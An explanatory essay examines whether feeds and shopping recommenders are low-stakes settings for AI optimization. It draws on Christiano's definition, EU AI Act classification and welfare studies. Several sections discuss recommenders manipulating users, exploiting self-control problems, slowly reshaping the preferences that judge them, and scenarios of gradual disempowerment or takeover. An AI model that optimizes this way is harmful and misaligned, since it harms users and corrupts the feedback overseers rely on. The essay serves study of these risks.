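# Are consumer recommendation and commerce low-stakes settings for optimizing AI?

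## How do feeds and shops optimize with AI, and why is this called low-stakes?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user from a large set, usually by predicting what the user will do. The items can be videos, posts, songs, news stories, advertisements or things to buy. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces modern recommenders back to the "collaborative filtering" programs of the 1990s. Most recommenders still work by finding patterns across users (people who liked this also liked that). Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, so a news app can show someone a story about an event she doesn't yet know has happened.

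Companies optimize these systems by picking a measurable quantity and repeatedly adjusting the software to increase it. For feeds, the quantity is mostly engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Stray and colleagues report that direct optimization for profit is furthest along in online shopping, whereas subscription services need people to stay subscribed for years, and current designs struggle with outcomes that far off.

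Lawmakers, regulators and some computer scientists have treated feeds and shops as fairly harmless places to let AI optimize, because one bad recommendation does little damage. Some researchers have even proposed using recommenders to test methods of making AI do what people want.

### One recommendation, step by step

When a woman opens a video app, the platform might have a hundred million videos, far too many to examine one by one before her screen fills. So a quick, crude program first gathers a few hundred candidates, such as new videos from channels she follows, videos that people with similar histories watched, and videos popular in her city that day.

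A slower and more accurate model then goes through the candidates. (A model here is a program that gets its behaviour from numerical settings, which a computer has adjusted to fit past examples, and not from rules that somebody wrote by hand.) For each video the model estimates several things, such as the chance that she clicks, the minutes she will watch and the chance that she shares it. But a ranking needs one number per item, so engineers combine the predictions with weights:

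score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × E(minutes) + w₃ × P(share)

P is a probability, and E is an expected value, the average over every time the app shows the video, including when she ignores it. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 10. These numbers are invented, and real systems often combine many more predictions, but the arithmetic is the same.

Video A advertises a surgeon's shocking discovery. The user has a 0.30 chance of clicking, but people who click leave after about 80 seconds, so her expected watch time is 0.4 minutes. The chance that she shares it is 0.01. Video B is a bread-baking lesson. She has only a 0.12 chance of clicking, but people who click stay for seven and a half minutes, so her expected watch time is 0.9 minutes. The chance that she shares it is 0.02.

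- A: 1 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.60
- B: 1 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.77

The bread video ranks first. If the weight on minutes is cut from 0.5 to 0.1, the surgeon video (A) scores 0.44 and the bread video (B) scores 0.41, so the surgeon ranks first, even though nothing about the woman or the videos has changed. People at the company chose the weights, and in doing so they decided much of what the system is for.

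The app then logs what it showed her, in which position, and what she did. Engineers use the logs to retrain the model so that its predictions come closer to what users actually did. Her taps tonight slightly affect everybody's rankings tomorrow. A shop runs the same loop but scores items differently, for instance by multiplying the chance of a purchase by the profit on the item.

Clicks and minutes are proxy objectives, measurable quantities that a system optimizes in place of what people want. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe how, early on, recommenders that optimized for clicks favored attention-grabbing titles over good content. Yahoo and Facebook responded by adding dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list. Facebook also looked at the ratio of clicks to shares. Hand-made measures like these proved too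 imprecise even for identifying clickbait, an uncontroversial concept, and most large systems now train a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) on examples labelled by human raters.

With such a classifier, a company can add "less clickbait" to the training objective, remove or demote individual items at serving time, or track the amount of clickbait as a key metric and favor launching changes that lower it. Companies typically base these launch decisions on an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results.

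The score above measures each item separately. In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward over many steps. A recommender trained this way might show a user something today because it makes a visit next week more likely.

Companies are also starting to build chatbots and shopping assistants on language models, which predict text piece by piece. They often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a store's own sales conversations.

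Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what the people it serves or affects want from it. In the 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues say that for recommenders these people are users, system designers and society as a whole. One of their examples is a navigation app that starts sending traffic through a quiet neighbourhood, which affects residents who never use the app.

### Who calls it low-stakes

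In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that not every machine-learning system needs to be interpretable, meaning that someone can explain it to a human in understandable terms. Their examples are ad servers (the software that picks which advertisement fills a slot), postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, all of which run without human intervention. They say explanations may be unnecessary either because unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or because people have studied the problem and validated the system well enough in real use to trust it despite its imperfections. They don't say which reason applies to which example. A mid-air collision has significant consequences, so the first reason is presumably meant for ad servers and perhaps postal code sorting.

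The paper makes this remark in passing, so it would be unfair to read it as a considered verdict on advertising. Doshi-Velez and Kim go on to argue that the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that something people care about was left out of the mathematical statement of the problem. One of their five scenarios is an algorithm that optimizes a proxy for the ultimate goal, such as a clinical system that optimizes cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. An ad server that maximizes clicks fits this description about as well. Exempting ad servers from the need for explanation therefore has to rest entirely on the consequences being insignificant, which the paper assumes.

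The low-stakes label has a more official basis in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four classes: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements for data, documentation and human oversight, among other things. When negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* put recommender systems and spam filters in the minimal class. The Commission wrote that such systems would get a "free-pass" because they present "only minimal or no risk for citizens' rights or safety". *Risk levels*, a page from Germany's telecoms and network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions with spam filters, customer service chatbots and computer games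 as uses without particular risks. The page also gives the Act's definition of risk, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add some social media recommender systems to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the final law did not include them. The proposal applied to "very large online platforms", which the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Parliament reasoned that so many people use these platforms that they can strongly influence online safety, public opinion, elections and democratic processes. The proposal covered only recommendations of user-generated content on social media, so it would not have applied to shops or music services.

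In another amendment in the same package, the Parliament wanted regulators to judge risk by severity, intensity, probability *and duration*, and to ask whether a harm falls on one person or on many. Its example was a harm that is very likely to affect a group of people at low intensity over a long time, which is the kind of harm critics attribute to feeds. The Act's final recital on the subject refers to severity and probability.

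The proposed entry for recommenders did not make the AI Act's final list of high-risk uses. Talks on the list in October 2023 "proved inconclusive", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note written to prepare for the December round. After the deal, the law firm Wiggin reported that the proposal did not appear to have been included, and *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, from the regulatory news service MLex, states that negotiators rejected it. MLex adds that the Act's provisions on self-employment might still bring recommenders into its scope. The Act's outright bans might also apply, since Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* reads the official guidelines on prohibited practices as leaving room for the bans to cover opaque recommender systems.

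Annex III lists AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that general content recommenders should not count, even though they recommend political content among other things and so "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions". The classification depends on the purpose the provider has defined. A specialised recommender that targets political advertisements is high-risk because its purpose is to influence voters. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy-support organisations, has asked for a middle category. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) recommends covering recommenders that a platform has specifically tuned to amplify or suppress electoral content, and expects final guidelines by the end of 2026.

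The Commission acknowledges that a feed may sway opinions but still doesn't classify it as high-risk. That legal line is defensible, though it makes the classification weak evidence about how much harm feeds do.

The European Commission's first yearly review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), has a similar limit. It does not propose adding recommenders, though it marks "addictive design" for close monitoring. To join the list, a use must pose a demonstrable risk comparable to those of the uses already there. The Commission looked for such risks partly in a database of 3,791 AI incidents, drawn mostly from media coverage between January 2024 and May 2025. An incident database is good for finding events, but a small effect spread over millions of people for years might never produce one.

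It also pointed out that the Digital Services Act already applies. That law requires very large platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms. A big social media feed in Europe is therefore minimal-risk under one statute and a possible source of systemic risk under another.

### The case for the label

There is a good argument for calling feeds and shops low-stakes, and it starts with how little harm a single mistake does. If an app shows someone a dull video, she loses two seconds and scrolls past it. If a shop suggests a lamp to someone who has just bought one, the shop looks a bit foolish. A model that misreads a medical scan or wrongly turns down a loan can do much more harm.

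A user can also close the app, and a shopper can try another store, whereas an asylum seeker can't take her application to a competing border agency. When enough people stop coming back, the company sees it in its figures and has a financial reason to find out why.

Feeds and shops also have enough data to detect very small effects. Suppose a shop tests whether a new ranking raises the share of visitors who buy something from 5.0% to 5.1%. With a million visitors in each arm of an A/B test, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000,000), or about 0.03 percentage points. A true difference of 0.1 points is more than three times the standard error, so the shop can usually distinguish it from chance. A hospital comparing two groups of a thousand patients on an outcome with a similar base rate would have a standard error of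 nearly a full point and could not reliably detect an effect that small.

Finally, engineers can reverse their changes. They can test a new model on 1% of users, keep the old one available, and switch back within minutes if the results are bad. Together, these conditions come close to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long time is important.

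I would be wrong to call any of these points false, but they all lean on somebody noticing the error.

A company can undo a change in minutes once a number on the dashboard has dropped, but a harm that nobody measures takes much longer to fix. Stray and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that, in practice, companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and that the problems most visible to the designers get attention first. A repair then takes months, if not years, because it requires user research, new metrics, labelled data and retrained classifiers. Meanwhile, the feed keeps serving recommendations, each with little at stake. A fix can also create new problems. A company that moves from optimizing clicks to optimizing time in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction, which is harder to quantify.

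## What conditions make a setting low-stakes?

Christiano set out his definition in 2021 to narrow the alignment problem. Assuming low stakes let him work on finding a good objective for an AI system to optimize, and leave for later the problem of a system that does something disastrous in a situation its training didn't cover. He didn't say that feeds or shops satisfy this assumption, and whether they do depends on more than the size of each mistake.

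### The definition

An AI system receives a series of inputs and produces an output for each one. In a feed, an input might be a woman opening the app, and the output might be the video at the top of her screen. T is the number of outputs over the whole period.

ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that one output can change total utility, which is a number for how well things turn out overall. To isolate a single output, Christiano imagines that the system makes one choice and that an aligned system makes every choice after it. The gap between the best and the worst choice at that step is the most that the output can cost, and ρ is a ceiling on this gap across all steps.

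k is the latency, meaning the number of outputs the system produces before engineers can train it on what happened and put the new version to work. If they retrain overnight on each day's data, k is about one day's worth of outputs.

The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

O(ρk√T)

where O(…) means "at most some constant times". The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before the first correction. The square root matters because it makes the total loss grow more slowly than the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions bring only ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Christiano adds that the bound only means something if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

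### Why a good objective would then be enough

When each decision is small and errors can be corrected quickly, little is lost while a model adapts to change. For example, a model trained on a shop's summer sales may make poor recommendations in December, but the shop can tolerate these errors while it collects December's data and retrains the model. In a hospital or a power station, engineers would have to anticipate such a change, because the first few errors could be terrible.

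Christiano's more formal argument starts from an imaginary history in which an aligned model makes every choice. Now swap in the real system's choices one at a time, starting with the earliest. Each swap lowers total utility by the difference between the aligned choice and the real one at that step. After T swaps the history is the real one, so

total loss = sum over all steps of [U(aligned choice) − U(real choice)]

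where U is the utility of making that choice and behaving well ever after. Training can push each term down, provided that the training signal is U. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's settings slightly after each batch of examples. For convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl, mathematicians have proved that it keeps a sum like this one within a multiple of √T.

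The proof doesn't cover neural networks because they aren't convex. Christiano still expects a similar result, because a training method that fails to find good parameters limits the aligned model as well as the unaligned one. But that result would only compare a model with the best one training can find, which might make worse choices than a human editor.

The argument also assumes that engineers can compute U exactly. Christiano grants that they can't, since whether a decision was good may depend on facts that only come out years later. He settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. Feeds fall far short of even this standard because companies train them on clicks and minutes of use. The proof shows what a company would gain if it had the right objective, but doesn't show that it has one.

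### A billion recommendations a day

A hypothetical service makes one billion recommendations a day, each of which can waste at most 0.0001 user-hours, or about a third of a second. Even two seconds wasted on a dull video would exceed this very low limit.

If the company sees and corrects every error within a day, k is one billion and ρk is 100,000 user-hours, or 3.6 seconds for each of 100 million users. To show the effect of the square root, we can treat each day's output as a single decision that can lose users 100,000 hours and that the company corrects before the next day. If the hidden constant is 1, the loss over a year is at most 100,000 × √365, or about 1.9 million hours. A system that never improved could lose users 36.5 million hours.

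Now suppose the harm only shows after a year. The company may still retrain every night, but tonight's data contain no evidence of the harm. Individual recommendations are no more harmful than before, but k is effectively 365 billion, so ρk is 36.5 million hours.

If the objective does not measure the harm, retraining does not remove it, however often the company does it. The loss then grows in proportion to the number of recommendations and can reach 365 million hours after ten years. It may grow even faster if the ceiling is wrong, because recommendations that waste people's time can also raise watch time, and each round of training would then favour more of them.

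Even 36.5 million hours is only about 22 minutes per user per year, which is far from catastrophic. The total is small because the assumed ceiling, ρ, is low. A company can't establish that ceiling by looking at typical recommendations, because ρ is the maximum loss from a recommendation, including its later effects. If a video starts a habit that wastes one minute a day for a year, the loss is about six hours, roughly 60,000 times the assumed ceiling.

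### Five conditions

For a feed or a shop to count as low-stakes in the sense that makes Christiano's argument work, five things have to be true:

1. Each decision is small, counting its later effects (a low ρ).
2. People notice harm soon enough to correct it (a low k).
3. The objective registers the harm, so that training pushes against it.
4. People can reverse the harm, as well as the software that caused it.
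5. The system cannot change the people whose feedback judges it.

Whether a setting meets these conditions depends on the kind of harm. The same feed might meet all five when the harm is boring videos but fail several when the harm is lost sleep.

A harm can be noticed without being registered in the objective, as a study of a consumer chatbot suggests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even at a rate of one in ten thousand, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have ten thousand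 such conversations each day.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and serves as a reward in training. It sometimes scored the more worrying answer higher, even though it had been trained to value helpful, honest and harmless ones. A company could notice the problem in a research report and still make it worse by training on such approval. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't see what most users did next, and the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

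A company can reverse a change to its ranking model in minutes, but this doesn't by itself reverse the effects on users. In an experiment on X, switching the ranked feed on changed users' political attitudes, but switching it off did not have the opposite effect.

The condition about people is the easiest to overlook. Christiano's assumption rules out AI systems that *quickly* corrupt their own training process, but not ones that do so slowly. If a feed gradually teaches people to like what it shows them, their approval rises and the company's metrics improve, but people are now judging the feed by a different standard. Researchers have built mathematical models of recommenders that benefit from changing preferences in this way. Such changes also weaken the other safeguards, because the company relies on the same people to notice harm and signal it through their clicks and complaints.

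### When one model makes the same error for everyone

The billion recommendations are not a billion independent judgments, because one model makes them all.

Suppose a thousand newspaper editors each misjudge how important a story is, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation (typical spread) of one unit. Most of the overstatements and understatements cancel out, so the average error across the thousand audiences is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03 units. If a single model picks the story for all of them, nothing cancels and the average error is typically a full unit. If the errors are partly correlated, with a correlation of c between any two, the typical average error can't fall below √c, however many audiences there are. A correlation of only 0.01 leaves an average error of about 0.1 units, about three times as much as with independent editors.

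A billion small losses of time add up to the same expected total whether or not they are related. Whether small effects are related does matter for outcomes that depend on the average, such as an election result or the price of a product. Pushing many voters slightly in the same direction might decide a close election, while equally small pushes in random directions would barely change the result.

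Researchers call the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop across a region. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning the practice because of that analogy, and gives more weight to the objection that a mix of algorithms has informational advantages. A mix might help with recommendation feeds, for example, because an A/B test can't reveal an error that every version shares.

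The freedom to leave is a large part of the case for calling these products harmless, but it is worth less when competing products share a model. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that welfare can fall when many firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative each firm has, because the firms then make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes related work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who measured how often systems with shared components exclude the same individuals. Musicians whom one app's model undervalues can try another app, but they may get the same result if both apps build on the same model.

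On the other hand, a company can quickly fix a shared model for everyone who uses it, whereas nobody could correct a thousand editors that quickly. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also gives some reason to think shared errors needn't last. In the freight market it studies, prices, capacities and ratings respond to AI agents' choices. The agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models the agents used.

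### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Christiano imagines a low-stakes world with so many safeguards around infrastructure, government and personal decisions that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He argues that AI could still do enormous damage there if people can't understand what it is doing in each piece.

His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes such a decline. Trial and error works much better for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, than for goals like helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her. Machine learning widens this gap by making trial and error much more powerful. In the essay's example, companies go on delivering value "as measured by profit" until most of the profit comes from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators.

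In Christiano's story, people cope for a while by spotting problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Platforms went through this stage on a small scale with clickbait. Later, fixing proxies becomes too complex for people, so they automate it, and the automated systems pursue measurable goals of their own. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because by many measures people are getting richer. Clickbait fits the early part of the story but is not evidence for the later part, which depends on systems much more capable than a ranking model.

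*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of risk that AI could lead to human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Most writing about existential risk from AI focuses on *decisive* risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. *Accumulative* risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to cope, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

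She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI assistants inside recommender systems continually manipulate people in ways adapted to each person, while surveillance, unemployment and insecure household devices cause further damage. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't organise a response. In this story, recommenders help explain why nobody can stop the collapse, though they don't cause it.

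Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, each of them minor on its own. The comparison depends on how long the harm lasts. Carbon dioxide accumulates because it stays in the air for a long time, while a harm that fades overnight doesn't accumulate. Suppose each day's recommendations add one unit of harm, and a fraction d of the existing harm fades every day. The total then levels off at 1/d units, which is two units if half fades daily and a thousand if a thousandth does. If none fades, the total grows without limit. Applying the argument to feeds therefore requires evidence about how long their effects last, which her scenario doesn't include.

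*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI takes over most of this work and thought, these systems will no longer depend on people, and people will lose much of their influence.

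Kulveit and colleagues use feeds and shops as early examples in their argument that people could lose control of the economy and the state to AI. They write that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and they expect stronger AI to find psychological weaknesses more efficiently. They also say that people have so far handed over only a small share of economic choices to systems for product recommendation, trading and logistics. Evidence that feeds cause harm would support their claim that AI can follow a bad incentive more effectively than people did. It wouldn't show that people are about to lose control of the economy or the state, which requires AI to replace human labour on a huge scale.

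### Would people notice and adapt?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the gradual disempowerment paper, that a slow problem gives people time to deal with it. He thinks people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and can respond more effectively then, perhaps with AI's help. He accepts that AI already exploits psychological weaknesses, for example on TikTok, but he thinks the people it exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing instead. He says this argument isn't conclusive.

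Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on history to object that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance, regulation and conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have bargained and gone on strike for rules on AI. People also tend to push back when they feel something is taking away their freedom, which psychologists call reactance.

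This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length whether people would notice and coordinate. They reply that pressure on one system spreads to the others. If voters want the state to protect jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. A state that hands out the wealth AI creates may protect people from poverty, but this makes them more dependent on the state and gives it less need of them.

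Jedlička agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that societies learn. People have slowly become more aware of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and Kulveit and colleagues call such learning cultural "antibodies". They worry that AI will produce new hazards faster than people can develop defences. The disagreement is therefore about relative speed, which historical examples alone can't settle. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, since the societies available for study are mostly those that survived. He adds that some risks become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels.

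The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a middle position in *AI as normal technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They judge accumulated social harms to be extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They recommend building resilience, meaning the capacity to limit damage from problems nobody can predict, for instance by protecting the free press and requiring companies to report harms. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

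Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch badly behaved systems early. For example, a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would soon be shut down if it ignored traffic laws on the way. That failure is obvious, as were the textile workers' lost wages. But a feed that gets more watch time by leaving people slightly worse informed passes its tests, and its users may not know that they have lost anything. Davidson's argument about copying those who flourish has the same limit, as he recognises. When he tries to make the best case for the opposing side, he imagines products whose flattery and addictiveness grow steadily more subtle, sold to people who would rather not hear about the risks.

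So the reply that societies adapt works best for harms that are visible and that fade or can be undone. Europe's Digital Services Act is one example of such adaptation, but legislation is slow compared with software. If a country takes ten years to recognise a harm and act on it, a service that makes a billion recommendations a day will have made 3.65 trillion by then.

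## Does maximizing engagement serve the people who use the product?

A company that trains a feed to increase engagement relies on revealed preference, economists' assumption that people's choices show what they want. This often works well enough. Someone who plays an album every day for a month probably likes it, and a system that finds her similar albums helps her.

The assumption that engagement shows what people want fails when people do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without quite deciding to. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

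Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform, like the host, means well, so any harm in their model comes from misreading what people do rather than from greed. A real company that sells advertising also earns more when people stay longer, which gives it less reason to check whether it has misread them.

### One more video

The model splits each user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and its judgment defines the user's benefit. The impulsive self reacts only to the video on the screen. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", it wants another video and the user keeps watching. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

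After each video, the user's reflective self is still interested with probability q. While it is interested, a video is worth v on average. Spending the same time on something else would have been worth W.

A session then has two phases. In the first she is still interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each gives her a net benefit of v − W. In the second she has had enough but can't stop. This goes on for p/(1 − p) videos on average, which are worth nothing to her and cost her W each. So, on average:

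videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W is 1. The table shows what happens when a company changes its feed in different ways (the numbers are invented).

| Feed | p | q | v | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
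| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Videos that are harder still to stop watching | 5/6 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Long tutorials where a short one would do | 0 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 20 | 4 |

An A/B test that counts videos can't distinguish the more interesting feed from the first of the more compulsive ones, because the user watches eight videos either way. If the company keeps raising p, she watches more videos until p passes 5/6, and then she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

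Their main result applies to any range of content. If the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item, as the tutorials do. Conversely, when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is of roughly equal value, maximizing engagement gets close to the best outcome for users.

A company could find out which situation it is in by asking people how they feel about the session they just finished. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish. Surveys produce far less data than click logs, but checking an objective takes much less data than training a ranking model.

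The model favors the platform by assuming that users correctly forecast what a visit will do for them. In the model, an app can waste all of the benefit it offers, but it can never leave users worse off than if they had stayed away. The model also leaves out habit by assuming that yesterday's scrolling has no effect on today's.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter (now X) offered both a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a feed of the newest posts from accounts the user followed. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users for the audit reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The researchers collected the first ten tweets that each feed would have shown each user. The users then went through these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including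 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users rated the ranked feed's tweets 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher overall than the plain feed's, a very small difference. They rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. The ranked feed's tweets expressed considerably more anger (0.47 SD), and reading them made people angrier (0.27 SD), though also slightly happier (0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they thought a company testing for return visits would come to favour pleasant content.

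Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Ranking therefore increased use while giving people almost no more of what they said they wanted. Users did slightly prefer its choices overall, so these results don't show that they would be better off without ranking.

Stated preferences are also an imperfect standard. When the researchers built a third feed from the tweets each user had rated best, it contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. The audit's baseline, the plain feed, had also been shaped by years of ranking, because a ranked feed influences whom people follow. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one, which isn't how people read Twitter.

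### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, tested whether people would act on their regrets, which surveys can't show. About 2,000 American adults let an app record their phone use, and the researchers paid some of them to cut back for three weeks on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day lower, which suggests that part of people's ordinary use is habit.

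Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, but weren't paid to use less. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, about 16%, over twelve weeks. Someone who always did what she wanted would have no reason to limit her future use. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 22-minute figure comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

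They also found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. This undermines the generous assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because people who misjudge the downsides of a visit may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

Perhaps users could train the feed instead, by refusing to touch whatever they later regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would take. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for ten minutes and a better one for four. If she always watches the better kind, she must refuse the tempting kind more than 60% of the time before the better kind brings the algorithm more minutes. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so in the model it is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead.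 The others end up serving the algorithm's objective. A small signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "I don't want this", makes the task much easier.

### Leaving for a few weeks

If more engagement meant more benefit, people who use an app for an hour a day should be noticeably worse off without it. Economists have tested this by paying people to deactivate their accounts.

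Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American Facebook users for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Of these, 61% were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for less than $102, and the researchers randomly assigned them either to do so or to a control group. Deactivating before the 2018 midterm elections freed about an hour a day and raised people's reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. They spent some of that time with friends and family and some watching television alone. They also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group did.

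A much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), was run before the 2020 election with Meta, which owns both platforms. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some stayed off the platform for six weeks, while the control group stayed off for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week group improved more than the control group, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

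These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to just above the 52nd percentile, which gives little support to the claim that social media has badly harmed the average adult's mood. But a company that treats time spent as a measure of benefit would expect people to feel worse after giving up a product they used heavily, and these people felt, if anything, slightly better.

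Mood is only part of what people get from an app. In the 2018 study, the typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, so people evidently valued something about it, perhaps the news, event invitations or family photographs. Self-control problems can inflate that price, but it would be condescending to assume they explain all of it.

Deactivation also removes the whole product, including messages, groups and advertisements. Unlike the Twitter audit, neither experiment isolates the effect of ranking by engagement. Both took place in the weeks before national elections, when a break from social media may improve mood more than usual.

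### Users who would prefer that nobody had it

A price of $100 might overstate the benefit for another reason. A student who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay on it loses touch with them, and she would want compensation for that even if she wished the app had never existed.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth tested whether TikTok and Instagram benefit their users, with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about a deactivation that would include most students at the same university. Users were willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have most students, including themselves, deactivate. By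 this measure, 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the product existed.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, Instagram lowers W, because time away from the app is worth less when everyone else is on it. Each student can therefore be right to open the app even though most of them would prefer a campus without it. The company could not discover that preference from individual behavioural data, however carefully it separated impulse from reflection. But the result comes from students, who may care more than most people about what their peers are doing, and a preference about four weeks might not hold for four years.

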